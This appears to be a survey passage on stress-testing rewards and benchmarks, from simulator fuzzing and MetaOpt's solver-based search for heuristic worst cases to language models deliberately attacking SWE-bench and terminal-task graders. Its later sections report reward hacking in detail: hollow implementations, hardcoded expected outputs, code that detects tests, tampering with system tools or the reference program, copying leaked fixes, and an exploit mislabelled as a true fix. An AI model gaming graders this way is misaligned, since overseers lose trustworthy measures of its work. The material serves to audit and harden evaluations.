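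When nobody fuzzes a simulator, a trained agent may be the first to find its flaws. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems. In one, two teams of agents learned to play hide-and-seek among movable boxes and ramps in the MuJoCo physics simulator. The hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner at an angle that sent it through the wall, where the seekers could not use it. The seekers learned to climb onto a box and "surf" it to the hiders' shelter, which worked because the simulator let agents apply a force to themselves even when they were not touching the ground.

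Fairly simple checks could have exposed both flaws. A fuzzer that pushed objects into walls at random angles and checked that none left the play area would have had a good chance of finding the first. The second breaks the rule that a body in mid-air can't speed itself up sideways. Neither check requires a trained agent, but someone has to think of each rule beforehand.

Another account describes a flaw that is harder to anticipate. Researchers were training agents to fight small battles in StarCraft II, and the rewards rose as expected. When the researchers watched the battles, they saw that the agents had learned to run out of the area in which they controlled their units. The game's built-in AI then took over and fought competently for them. The agents broke no physical law, so a fuzzer like PHYFU would have found nothing. A scripted policy that only ran away would have revealed the flaw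 by winning battles it should have lost.

Searches without a learning agent find similar flaws. In *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search* (2026), a program searched for solar-panel shapes that scored well in a simulation. Its first runs produced extremely high scores by leaving parts of the structure floating in the air and exploiting the coarse steps of the optics simulator.

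### Does guided fuzzing beat random testing?

Ray's experiments had no random-testing baseline, so they do not show how much keeping promising inputs helped. PHYFU's experiments compared runs with and without its scheduling rule, which favoured seeds that were far from any that had already passed. The rule typically increased the number of error-triggering inputs by 30 to 40 percent. The increases ranged from 13 to 195 percent and were largest for errors that required several simultaneous collisions. Scheduling took less than three of the 192 hours.

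MDPFuzz (2022) searches for starting situations in which a trained policy fails, such as an arrangement of traffic that makes a driving policy crash. It keeps a mutated situation if the policy earns less reward there than before, or if the resulting sequence of states is improbable under a statistical model of earlier runs. The second rule is a form of coverage guidance, where coverage means the states the policy has visited.

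Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, found serious bugs in MDPFuzz's original code and rewrote it from the published description. They compared the rewritten version with one that lacked coverage guidance and with random testing, on seven tasks and with 5,000 tests for each method. The version without coverage guidance found at least as many failures as the full version on every task, including 33 percent more in the CARLA driving simulator and 175 percent more in an aircraft collision-avoidance task. Computing coverage also more than doubled the running time on every task except CARLA.

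Both fuzzers beat random testing on six of the seven tasks. They did no better than random testing on the seventh, in which a spacecraft has to land on the Moon. This task had by far the rarest failures, at about 0.5 percent of starting situations, and they were concentrated in certain regions, which ought to favor a guided search.

Kang, You and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, ran five fuzzers and random testing for 12 hours each in three environments: MountainCar, where a car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley; BipedalWalker, where a two-legged robot crosses rough ground; and CARLA. They counted a failure only if a second, more reliable policy could complete the same task. This differential test screens out impossible situations. The table shows the average number of distinct failures over five runs.

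| Method | MountainCar | BipedalWalker | CARLA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MDPFuzz (updated) | 5,861 | 11,945 | 291 |
| Random testing | 5,731 | 8,026 | 157 |
| QDFuzz | 5,455 | 7,330 | 195 |
| G-Model | 1,210 | 1,050 | 188 |
| CureFuzz | 1,045 | 1,000 | 140 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 | 97 | 77 |

Kang and colleagues used an updated version of MDPFuzz because the replication had found that simpler rules often worked better, so that version's success is not evidence for the original coverage guidance. Random testing came second in the two simpler environments, ahead of four methods designed to improve on it, largely because it ran more tests in the same time. In MountainCar, it ran about 627,000 tests, compared with 446,000 for MDPFuzz and 86,000 for CureFuzz.

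Guidance helped more when each test was slow. MDPFuzz's failure rate per test was 1.4 times that of random testing in MountainCar, 1.8 times in BipedalWalker and 2.3 times in CARLA, although its CARLA results varied widely between runs. Its CARLA failures fell into only two groups of similar behaviour, while those from random testing fell into about six.

Both studies tested trained policies, not rewards, so their failure counts do not carry over to rewards. A crashed car is also easier to recognise than an undeserved score. Reward designers should still always include random testing as a baseline, and any guidance has to find enough extra errors to justify the time it takes. That standard is harder to meet for an answer checker that runs in a millisecond than for a slow simulation.

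Random testing takes much longer when errors are rare. In the comparison by Kang and colleagues, the policies failed on between 1 and 7 percent of random inputs, whereas the docking errors described earlier affected fewer than one molecule in 10,000. If one input in 100,000 triggers an error and a checker takes a millisecond per input, random testing finds an error in about 100 seconds on average. At about 18 seconds per input, the speed of the CARLA tests, it would take three weeks.

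## Solving for the input with the largest gap

If the score under test and the ground truth can both be written as equations, a designer can use a solver to find the input on which they differ most. The solver takes an objective and a list of constraints and can rule out whole families of inputs at once, whereas a fuzzer tries inputs one at a time. The solver can therefore find errors that random testing would take weeks to reach.

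Much of this work comes from computer networking, where operators rely on heuristics, quick rules that usually give a good answer but not always the best one. Let H(x) be the heuristic's result on input x and OPT(x) the best possible result. If higher results are better, the search is

> maximise OPT(x) − H(x) over all allowed x

If the result is something to minimize, such as a number of bins, the gap is H(x) − OPT(x). The heuristic's result is an engineered score. For example, someone who rates a network by how much traffic the heuristic can carry is using H as a proxy for OPT.

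### One optimisation inside another

Microsoft has used a heuristic called demand pinning to route traffic on its wide-area network. The heuristic sends any demand at or below a threshold along its shortest path, and an optimiser then routes the rest. *Finding Adversarial Inputs for Heuristics using Multi-level Optimization* (Namyar, Arzani and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example with three demands: 50 units from node 1 to node 3, 100 from node 1 to node 2, and 100 from node 2 to node 3. The shortest path from node 1 to node 3 runs through node 2, over two links that can each carry 100 units. A longer path through nodes 4 and 5 can carry 50.

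With a threshold of 50, the heuristic sends the first demand through node 2. That leaves room for only 50 units of each of the other demands, so the network delivers 150 units. The optimal routing sends the first demand along a longer path and delivers all 250. The gap is 100 units, or 40 percent of the optimum.

Finding either total means solving an optimisation problem for the given demands. A search for the worst demands therefore has an outer problem of choosing the demands x and two inner problems of choosing routes for x. Standard solvers do not accept nested problems.

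Putting all the variables into one problem does not work, because the outer objective rises as H falls. A solver that controlled the heuristic's routes could leave all the traffic undelivered and report a large but meaningless gap. The solver can safely choose the optimal routes, because the outer objective rises with OPT and maximising it already produces the best routes.

### How MetaOpt removes the nesting

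Namyar and colleagues built MetaOpt, which rewrites an inner problem only when necessary. For demand pinning, it copies the constraints of the optimal routing into the outer problem unchanged. It then replaces the instruction "choose the heuristic's best routes" with constraints that only the best routes satisfy.

A single link shows how this works. Suppose the link has capacity c, the demand is d, and the heuristic delivers as much as it can, an amount f. The constraints f ≤ d and f ≤ c also allow any smaller amount, including zero. Duality theory supplies what is missing. Add two unknowns λ and μ, neither of them negative, and require

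> λ + μ ≥ 1 and f = λd + μc

The sum λd + μc is never below min(d, c), and f is never above min(d, c). The sum and f can be equal only if f = min(d, c), so the solver can no longer pick a lower value for f.

MetaOpt can use this rewrite or a related one based on the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions. Both are exact when the inner problem is convex (roughly, when it has no local optima besides the best one). But both multiply unknowns together, as in λd when the outer problem is also choosing d, and these products slow a solver badly.

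MetaOpt can limit each demand to a few values. For demand pinning, the researchers used zero, the threshold and the maximum. A yes-or-no variable selects each value, and the product of a yes-or-no variable and an ordinary number can be turned into linear constraints. The restriction has little effect on the gap, because the worst demands tend to be at these extremes. On a 12-node network called B4, it changed the gap for demand pinning by 4 percent.

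Adding constraints on x keeps the inputs realistic. Namyar and colleagues capped every demand at half the average link capacity. In some runs they also allowed large demands only between nodes at most four links apart, because real traffic is mostly local.

For large networks, MetaOpt also divides the network into clusters, finds the worst demands within each, holds those fixed, and adds the worst demands between pairs of clusters. On the largest networks tested, MetaOpt did not find large gaps with either rewrite without this step.

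### A worked case with six items

Some heuristics need no duality, because their rules determine every step. First-fit decreasing sorts items from largest to smallest and puts each into the first bin with room. With items of size 4, 4, 3, 3, 3 and 3 and bins that hold 10, the heuristic puts both 4s in the first bin and three of the 3s in the second, so the last 3 needs a third bin. Two bins are enough if each holds one 4 and two 3s, which add up to 10.

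MetaOpt writes the first-fit rule with two sets of yes-or-no variables. Let f_ij be 1 if item i fits in bin j when its turn comes, and let α_ij be 1 if the item goes there. Then

> α_ij ≤ (f_ij + sum over earlier bins k of (1 − f_ik)) / j

and each item's α values must add up to 1. When the first 3 arrives, bin 1 already holds 8 and the other two are empty, so its f values are 0, 1 and 1. The formula gives limits of 0, 1 and 2/3. Since α can only be 0 or 1, the item has to go into bin 2.

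The solver looks for six sizes that can fit into two bins but make first-fit decreasing use as many bins as possible. It works through combinations of the yes-or-no choices and discards those that no sizes can satisfy. One combination is the three-bin packing above. If the two large items have size a and the four small ones have size b, this combination requires the following:

| Condition | Reason |
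| --- | --- |
| 2a ≤ 10 | Both large items go into bin 1 |
| 2a + b > 10 | No small item fits beside them |
| 3b ≤ 10 | Three small items go into bin 2 |
| 4b > 10 | The fourth does not fit |
| a + 2b ≤ 10 | Two bins would have been enough |

If sizes are whole numbers, 3b ≤ 10 and 4b > 10 allow only b = 3. Then 2a + 3 > 10 and a + 6 ≤ 10 allow only a = 4. First-fit decreasing provably never uses more than 11/9 of the optimal number of bins plus 6/9. When the optimum is two bins, that limit is about 3.1, so first-fit decreasing uses at most three, and no other instance that fits in two bins can have a larger gap.

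Random testing would find such a case fairly slowly, even in this tiny problem. Only 435 of the million possible sequences of six whole-number sizes from 1 to 10, or about one in 2,300, fit in two bins but make the heuristic use three. A search that follows small improvements would have none to follow near the example, because changing any one size by 1 removes the gap completely.

If fractions are allowed, the same conditions describe a region instead of a point. With b = 3, for example, any a above 3.5 and up to 4 satisfies them. A designer can learn more from a region than from one bad input. *Towards Safer Heuristics With XPlain* (2024) proposes reporting such regions, along with the choices that make the heuristic fail there.

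### The gaps MetaOpt found

Namyar and colleagues tested demand pinning and a second routing heuristic, POP, which divides the demands into random groups, gives each group an equal share of every link, and routes the groups separately. The table shows the largest gaps they found, as a percentage of the network's total link capacity.

| Network | Nodes | Demand pinning | POP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
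| Cogentco | 197 | 33.9 | 20.8 |
| Uninett2010 | 74 | 28.4 | 20.2 |
| B4 | 12 | 13.2 | 17.9 |
| Abilene | 10 | 12.7 | 17.3 |
| SWAN | 8 | 2.3 | 22.1 |

Delivered traffic can never exceed total capacity, so as a share of the optimal traffic the shortfalls are at least this large.

On Cogentco, limiting long-distance demands cut the share of node pairs with any traffic from 54 to 12 percent but lowered the gap for demand pinning only from 33.9 to 33.4 percent. Such demands might still never occur in practice, because locality is just one feature of real traffic and the solver picked the worst local pattern.

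The researchers also ran both heuristics and kept the better result. The two seemed to have different weaknesses. Demand pinning does badly when distant nodes exchange small amounts, and POP does badly when large demands that share a link end up in the same group. But the combination reduced the gap on Cogentco by only 6 percent, because MetaOpt found demands with both features. A search that targets two checks at once may therefore find inputs where both fail, even if that rarely happens on ordinary inputs.

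In bin packing, MetaOpt reproduced a known worst case for first-fit decreasing, in which the heuristic uses eight bins and the optimum is six. For items with two dimensions, such as memory and processing power, it found a 12-item input that makes the heuristic use eight bins when the optimum is four. The best earlier example with that optimum used 24 items and made the heuristic use six bins. From the pattern in such examples, Namyar and colleagues proved that for every optimum k above 1, some input makes the heuristic use at least 2k bins.

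The third area was packet scheduling, which determines the order in which a network switch sends data. SP-PIFO is a heuristic that approximates an ideal priority queue with several simpler queues. MetaOpt found traffic for which SP-PIFO delayed the most urgent packets three times as long as the ideal queue would. MetaOpt can also compare two heuristics with each other instead of with an optimum. It found one sequence of 18 packets on which AIFO, a competing heuristic, put packets in the wrong order 37 times and SP-PIFO 6 times, and another sequence on which AIFO did so 11 times and SP-PIFO 24 times.

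### What the guarantee covers

Each gap MetaOpt reports comes with the input that produces it, so anyone can run both algorithms and confirm the result, but the true worst case may be larger. MetaOpt is guaranteed to find the maximum gap only if the solver finishes on an exact rewrite of the problem, and then only for the chosen problem size and input constraints. Limiting demands to a few values, splitting the network or stopping at a time limit removes that guarantee. The 2.3 percent gap found for demand pinning on SWAN is therefore evidence that the heuristic does well there, but not an upper bound on the heuristic's error.

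The result also applies to the mathematical model of the heuristic, which someone has to write and which may differ from the code in use. In *Robust Heuristic Algorithm Design with LLMs* (2025), the researchers wanted new adversarial inputs each time a language model revised a heuristic, but most tools would have needed a new mathematical model for each version. They instead generated the inputs once, for the original heuristic, and reused them.

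### Local optima

Black-box methods avoid the modelling by running the two programs and using only their results. Hill climbing makes a small random change to an input and keeps it if the gap grows. Simulated annealing sometimes accepts a change that shrinks the gap, so that it can escape a local maximum. Evolutionary search keeps a pool of inputs with large gaps and varies them, much like the mutation-based fuzzers in the previous section.

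These methods often stop at a local optimum, an input where no small change widens the gap even though much worse failures exist elsewhere. On Cogentco and B4, MetaOpt found gaps 1.7 to 17 times as large as the next best method did, and the black-box searches improved little even after many hours. *Heuristic Analysis from Source Code via Symbolic-Guided Optimization* (Karimi, Kakarla and colleagues, 2026) gives a smaller example with five demands. Hill climbing found no gap from four random starting points in 20 minutes each, but it found a large one in five minutes from a starting point the researchers chose by hand.

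The tool *MetaEase* gets its starting points from the heuristic's source code. It finds inputs that send the program down different branches and starts one search from each branch. To choose each search's direction, it runs the heuristic on 100 nearby inputs, fits a smooth curve to the results and takes the slope. It calculates the slope of the optimum from the optimum's equations, so it doesn't have to solve the optimization problem again at every step.

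For demand pinning, MetaEase found between 91 and 100 percent of MetaOpt's gap on four networks and 63 percent on the fifth. It did much better than MetaOpt on a heuristic that routes the largest fifth of demands first, which is hard to express in equations because it involves sorting. On Abilene, MetaEase found a gap of 30 percent, while MetaOpt found 0.02 percent with four times the time limit. MetaEase isn't guaranteed to find the largest gap, and its results depend heavily on the starting points. The gap it found for demand pinning on Abilene fell from 21.9 percent to 0.5 percent with random starting points, and to 0.2 percent with ones suggested by GPT-5, a language model from 2025.

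Another way around local optima is to search over programs that generate inputs. *The Art of Being Difficult* (Nikoleit, Anand et al., 2026) uses FunSearch, an evolutionary method in which a language model rewrites short programs and the highest-scoring ones are kept. One target was best-fit bin packing, which puts each arriving item into the fullest bin with room for it. Items arrived in random order, and the score was the average number of bins used divided by the optimum. The best previously known instance scored 1.3. Local search found an instance with 13 unrelated item sizes that scored 1.478, and FunSearch found one with a few repeated sizes that scored 1.497.

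The gain in score was small, but the item sizes repeated in a pattern that the researchers could simplify. They reduced it to instances such as six items of size 1/6 and seven of size 1/7, which fill two bins exactly if items of the same size go together. As the numbers of items grow, the score approaches 1.5. The methods differed more on a puzzle about placing fuel along a circular road. Local search reached a ratio of 2.11, FunSearch reached 3.05, and the researchers' refinement of FunSearch's program reached 4.65.

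### When the ground truth is too slow

All these searches need a ground truth that can be written as equations or computed for every candidate. Neither is possible when the ground truth comes from a laboratory assay or a day of human review, but the designer can still maximise the engineered reward R'(x) alone and test the top scorers, as docking teams do. If the reward is a smooth formula, its gradient shows how to change each part of x to raise the score. Otherwise, the designer can use hill climbing or evolutionary search.

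If the reward is mostly sound, however, the ground-truth evaluator will spend much of its limited time confirming good results. A designer with some past verdicts can do better by training a model on them to predict failures, then testing the configurations it rates most likely to fail.

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) presents an early version of this idea from DeepMind. It tested trained policies, so the ground truth was whether a simulated car hit a wall or a simulated humanoid fell over. The predictor f(x) estimated the chance of failure from a starting condition x, such as the shape of the track.

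After about 300,000 training attempts, a typical humanoid policy fell once in 110,000 attempts, so collecting enough falls to train a predictor would have taken longer than training the policy. Uesato and colleagues instead trained the predictor on failures of earlier, weaker versions of the policy, which the training run had already recorded. They also gave the predictor the stage of training as an input, so it could learn how failures changed as the policy improved.

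The search drew a batch of starting conditions from the normal distribution, tested the policy on the one with the highest predicted chance of failure, and repeated this until the policy failed. The table gives medians over five policies in each setting.

| | Driving | Humanoid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attempts to find a failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Attempts to find a failure, with predictor | 5 | 33 |
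| Reduction in attempts | 198-fold | 3,100-fold |
| Speed-up in time, including training the predictor | 27-fold | 61-fold |

The savings in time are much smaller than the savings in attempts because training the predictor took 5 minutes for driving and 70 for the humanoid. The two would be closer if each test were slow, as with a real car or a laboratory assay.

The predictor also helped estimate how often a policy fails. Uesato and colleagues tested risky starting conditions more often than they normally occur, then gave each failure a correspondingly smaller weight. The weighting keeps the estimate correct on average. To get within a factor of three of the true rate 95 percent of the time, they needed 15,000 humanoid attempts instead of 510,000.

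The method assumes that weak and strong versions of a policy fail in similar ways. If the final policy has a new kind of failure, the predictor's training data contains no examples of it, and the predictor may steer the search elsewhere. A hand-written reward has no weaker versions from training, but its earlier drafts might serve the same purpose if the designer kept a record of their known errors. Uesato and colleagues did not test this, and a draft that fixed one loophole may have opened a different one.

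### Reward-maximising queries and realistic inputs

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, applied a reward-only search to rewards learned from a user's labels. Their method, ReQueST, generates trajectories, collects the user's labels for them and retrains the reward on those labels. It generates some of the trajectories to maximise the current reward. If the user labels one of these as poor, the designer has found a false accept without training a policy.

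In one task, an agent had to reach a goal region on a flat map and avoid a trap. The initial examples showed ordinary positions in the lower left and good ones further up and to the right, at the goal. The learned reward extrapolated this trend and gave its highest scores to the upper-right corner, well past the goal. The first reward-maximising queries landed in that corner, and the user labelled it neutral. After a few more rounds, the queries clustered inside the goal.

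Agents trained on the final reward never entered the trap, while those trained by two comparison methods had a failure rate of 75 percent. The task favoured ReQueST, because the comparison methods' queries could only cover places the agent visited in training, which were far from the trap. The user was a program that always answered correctly. ReQueST also used three other kinds of query, aimed at uncertain, low-scoring or novel behaviour. Leaving out the reward-maximising queries did not hurt performance in this task, so the other kinds apparently made up for their absence.

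Maximising a reward without limits can produce trajectories that no real system could follow and no user could judge. ReQueST therefore searches for

> maximise J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

where τ is a trajectory, J is the quantity sought (here the predicted reward) and p is a model's estimate of how likely the trajectory is. The weight λ sets the price of strangeness. A trajectory 1,000 times less likely than another has to score about 6.9λ higher to be chosen.

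The best value of λ depended on the task. On the map, the method needed λ = 0, since the trap lay outside ordinary experience. In a car-racing game, unrestricted queries were hard to interpret, and the method worked best when every trajectory had to follow the model's predictions of how the car moves.

The three approaches keep inputs realistic in different ways. MetaOpt excludes inputs that break a written rule, ReQueST penalises unlikely ones, and Uesato and colleagues tested only starting conditions drawn from the usual distribution. A network operator can reasonably ignore traffic that customers would never send, but a reward designer has less reason to ignore strange configurations, because an optimiser may produce them. Excluding only physically impossible inputs is safer than also excluding rare ones, although an exploit that is possible in principle may still never arise in training.

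## Language models as attackers of coding and agent tasks

Equations and gradients are little help in attacking the tests that grade coding agents. A test suite returns only pass or fail, and it scores programs, most of which stop working after a random change. Researchers therefore use language models as attackers, because a model can read a task, work out what the tests probably check, and write a program that passes them without doing what the task asks.

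### Test suites as rewards

The best-known coding tasks come from SWE-bench, a collection of problems that people reported and fixed in 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report, called an issue, and the code from before the fix, then submits a patch, a set of changes to the code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two sets of tests, hidden from the model, that the patch must pass in full. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and pass once the issue is fixed. The second set contains regression tests, which pass both before and after the fix and check that the patch has not broken anything else. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that OpenAI chose in 2024 after engineers reviewed 1,699.

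Developers also train models on tasks of this kind. According to *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), they usually collect pairs of issues and fixes from public projects, reset the code to an earlier version, and reward the agent when its patch passes the hidden tests. This makes the hand-written tests an engineered reward. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* points out that the projects' original developers wrote them to check one specific change, not to judge every possible solution.

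Terminal tasks work similarly. An agent receives an instruction, such as "configure a server", and carries it out by typing commands in a container, an isolated computing environment. A script written for that task then checks the result.

### Telling a model to cheat

Turning a model into an attacker takes little more than an extra instruction. In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) told the agent in each task to pass the verifier without doing the intended work. The agent then worked as usual, writing code and running commands. Some of its passing attempts still solved the task as intended, so the researchers had to separate these from the exploits afterwards.

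Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, call an attacker blind if it has only the task and its working environment, which is normally all that a model in training has. A verifier-aware attacker can also read the verifier's source code. One task was to write fast code for a graphics processor, and the verifier compared the code's speed with that of a reference program. Two verifier-aware attackers raised their scores by slowing down the reference program. Blind attackers did not find this trick in 49 attempts, although it did not strictly require access to the source code.

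### Comparing each exploit with the gold patch

Rajan attacked the first 50 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, except one whose official fix (the gold patch) failed in the test set-up. The attacker saw the issue, the tests that a fix had to turn from fail to pass, and the first 30 lines of the gold patch, labelled as the fix it must not submit. It proposed up to three patches per task and rated its confidence in each, and Rajan ran only those it rated 7 out of 10 or higher.

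The main attacker was Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025. Of the 127 patches that Rajan ran, 25 passed all the tests, and these covered 14 tasks. Rajan then compared each passing patch with the gold patch in two stages:

1. The first stage compared the text of the two patches, ignoring spacing, comments and one trivial difference in wording. Five of the 25 were the gold patch itself. On three tasks these were the only passing patches, so Rajan removed those tasks from the count.
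2. The second stage compared behaviour. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a script for each task that ran the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs and marked the inputs that the issue described. Rajan ran each script twice on the gold patch, discarded any input whose result varied, and then ran it on the remaining 20 patches. Two behaved like the gold patch on every input, and 18 did not.

This left 11 hackable tasks out of 49, or 22.4 percent. The first version of the paper, from June 2026, lacked these checks and reported 28.6 percent.

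Some of the 18 patches were blatant cheats. One detected whether particular tests were running and behaved correctly only then. Another returned the value that the test expected, whatever the input. Others were less clear, because a bug can have several valid fixes. Rajan therefore also made a stricter count, which included only tasks where the difference appeared on an input that the issue described.

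| Attacker | Tasks with a passing patch | Hackable tasks | Hackable on an input from the issue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 of 49 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 32 of 49 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, gold patch hidden | 24 of 49 | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The figures for Sonnet 5.5 are averages over three runs. The last column is probably too strict. For example, one patch worked only for the one name used in the test, which is plainly a cheat, but the script found no difference on an input from the issue. A person who read Sonnet 4's passing patches judged that a real hack had passed in 8 of the 49 tasks (16.3 percent). Nobody read the 179 differing patches from Sonnet 5.5, so the 57.8 percent figure is less certain.

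### When the attacker submits the right answer

When the gold patch was hidden, 28 of Sonnet 5.5's 91 passing "exploits" (31 percent) were the gold patch itself. When the excerpt was shown, 6 of 141 were (4 percent). Rajan attributes this to small fixes, where the shortest patch that passes the tests is often the fix. The attacker's output sometimes described an exploit as a real fix, and in one case labelled it a "minimal true fix".

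Memorization may also play a part. OpenAI gave GPT-5.2 a short hint about a Django task, and the model reproduced the gold patch exactly. That task is one of the three that Sonnet 4 passed only with the correct fix. Rajan's experiment can't separate the two explanations. Under either one, a designer who counted every pass by a model told to cheat as a false accept would mislabel many correct patches.

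The 32 percent rate is probably a better guide to training than the 57.8 percent rate, because a model in training does not see the gold patch. It usually doesn't see the tests either, whereas Rajan's attacker always did. But the attacker submitted at most three patches per task in each run, and a model in training may attempt the same task many more times. Seeing the tests makes attacks easier and having fewer attempts makes them harder, so none of the rates in the table is a limit on what a model could find in training.

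Rajan also tested whether public leaderboards could confirm the flags without running any exploits. Sonnet 5.5 had hacked 28 tasks in its first run. Across 134 submissions to SWE-bench, models passed those tasks 28.6 percentage points more often than other tasks of similar difficulty. The gap was nearly as large, at 27.1 points, for the 32 tasks on which the attacker had passed the tests in any way, honestly or not. Most of the gap therefore reflects how easy a task is to pass at all, so it is weak evidence that poor tests inflate scores, and a leaderboard is a poor substitute for checking each exploit.

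A smaller attack on R2E-Gym, a set of training tasks, found that two to four of 16 tasks were hackable. Rajan could not narrow the range because the run saved only excerpts of the exploits.

### Flaws that expose a whole benchmark

Rajan's attacker looked for weak tests one task at a time. A flaw in the surrounding software, which starts the tests and collects the results, can expose every task at once. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, built a system called BenchJack to look for such flaws. It directs a coding agent, Claude Code, through three stages:

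1. In reconnaissance, the agent reads the benchmark's code and maps how the scoring works, including every point where something the tested model controls reaches the evaluator.
2. In the flaw scan, it checks the code against eight known classes of flaw and records where each one occurs, how severe it is and which tasks it affects.
3. In exploit construction, it writes a program that tries to get the highest possible score without solving any task, runs it through the benchmark's official scoring, and improves it.

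The researchers derived the eight classes from earlier reports of models gaming benchmarks. They tested BenchJack on ten benchmarks for tasks such as programming, web browsing and operating a desktop computer. The last column shows the number of benchmarks in which each class was among the main flaws that made the exploit work. Some benchmarks count in two rows.

| Class | What goes wrong | Benchmarks |
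| --- | --- | --- |
| Isolation failure | The agent and the evaluator share an environment, so the agent can interfere with grading | 4 |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference solution | 2 |
| Remote code execution | The evaluator runs code that the agent supplied | 2 |
| Prompt injection | The agent's answer contains text that sways a language model acting as judge | 0 |
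| Weak string matching | The scorer accepts any answer that contains the expected word or number | 1 |
| Evaluation logic gaps | The scorer checks something easier than the task | 1 |
| Trusting untrusted output | The evaluator relies on results that the agent could have written | 4 |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has powers that the task doesn't need | 0 |

BenchJack reported 219 distinct flaws and produced a working exploit for every benchmark. Nine of the exploits earned near-perfect scores. The exception was AgentBench, a mixed collection of tasks, where the exploit covered every database task but less than 90 percent of all tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, the exploit took nine lines of code. The patch and the tests run in the same container, and the evaluator accepts any test results that container produces.

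The exploits' scores are stronger evidence than the count of flaws. If an exploit makes no attempt at the tasks, every pass it receives is false, so the researchers could confirm it without a reference solution. Many of the 219 flaws affect only one task, and some do no harm unless they occur with others. The researchers required exploits to use only information and actions available to a model under test. The exploit for WebArena, a web-browsing benchmark, seems to stretch that rule. The program that stood in for the tested model also answered the calls meant for the judge, which a real agent could not normally do.

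### Copying the answer

Models have exploited leaked answers without being told to cheat. Wang and colleagues cite IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model that got about a quarter of its correct SWE-bench answers by copying fixes from the project's history. *Avalon-M1* reports similar leaks in three public training environments. One exposed the official fix through the code's history, another revealed the names of hidden tests in its feedback, and a third left reference solutions where the agent could open them. *MiMo-V2.6* also describes leaked solutions as a recurring problem in code-repair tasks.

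Rajan's comparison with the gold patch would not flag a copied fix, because the copy behaves exactly like the original. The verifier is right to accept the copy if the reward is supposed to score only the patch, but if it is supposed to score the model's whole attempt, accepting the copy is a disagreement with ground truth, because the model solved nothing. Designers who want to avoid rewarding copying have to inspect how the model reached its answer or remove the leaked solutions before training.

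### An audit of 1,860 terminal tasks

The largest of these searches, by Bercovich and colleagues, covered five collections of terminal tasks. The attackers were Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, all without access to the verifiers' source code. The researchers first ran more than 40,000 attempts and found 395 tasks that looked hackable. They then ran 6,289 more attempts on those tasks. Of these, 4,848 passed the verifier, and a language model judge classified 3,632 of the passes as hacks.

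| Attacker | Hacks | Honest solutions | Honest share of passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,119 | 1,027 | 48% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1,018 | 151 | 13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,495 | 38 | 2% |

Nearly half of the passes by Opus 4.6 were legitimate solutions, even though the prompt told it to cheat. Without the judge, the audit would have overcounted Opus's hacks by much more than Gemini's.

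The most common class, with 2,243 attempts, was the hollow implementation, which passes the tests but contains no real logic. For example, a script meant to diagnose disks ignored the diagnostic data and guessed each disk's health from its file name. In 1,071 attempts, the agent fabricated the expected output. It read the verifier's code or an answer key in 529 and replaced or altered the system's own tools in 428. An attempt could belong to several classes.

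Many tasks had more than one weakness. One task asked the agent to set up a virtual display that supported three screen sizes. The attackers found three independent ways to pass, so blocking one would have left the others open. They could install empty packages under the right names, run a dummy process in place of the display, or replace the tool that reported the sizes.

Three papers report different numbers of hackable tasks. Bercovich and colleagues reported 331 of 1,860 in April 2026, Zhong and colleagues reported 323 of 1,968 in June, and *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reported 409 of 1,860. The total of 1,968 includes 108 duplicates because some tasks appear in more than one collection. With 1,860 as the total for all three, the rates are 18, 17 and 22 percent.

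All three papers report 3,632 hacks, so the highest count probably comes from assigning hacks to tasks differently, not from new attacks. The change is mostly in the Terminal-Bench collections. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, the count rose from 13 of 89 tasks in June to 47 in the later paper. The most recent figure is 409, but the evidence supports no estimate more precise than "about a fifth".

The judge's verdicts are another source of error. The researchers manually checked the first 49 environments with a confirmed hack and found no mistakes. Even if those 49 were a random sample, the result would be compatible with an error rate of up to about 6 percent.

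### Newer benchmarks

Developers have since released benchmarks meant to be harder to game. Rajan attacked four of them with Sonnet 5.5, generally making two attempts per task, one blind and one with the tests visible. A pass counted as a hack only if the submission then failed an additional test or a repaired grader that the reference solution passed.

| Benchmark | Tasks attacked | Hackable |
| --- | --- | --- |
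| SWE-bench Pro V2 | 100 | 23 |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 112 | 9 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | 62 | 2 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 67 | 1 |

SWE-bench Pro V2 had the highest rate even though its maintainers had just spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of the original 731 tasks. One task required a program that could rewrite any database query, but the attacker submitted a list of the 16 queries in the tests. Another 35 tasks accepted a patch that Rajan could not confirm as right or wrong, so the true figure may be well above 23. Only the attacker that had read the tests managed to hack the three hackable tasks in the two Terminal-Bench releases.

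The science tasks grade results such as fitted parameters, reconstructed maps and proofs. Rajan tested them with a second, more persistent attacker, an agent that could spend up to an hour on each task. Rajan told it to work out how the grader behaved, build an imitation of it, and try at least three kinds of attack, without reading the tests or tampering with the grading. None of its attacks succeeded on the 61 tasks it finished. Such results may be hard to fake because getting close enough to the right number usually requires doing the calculation.

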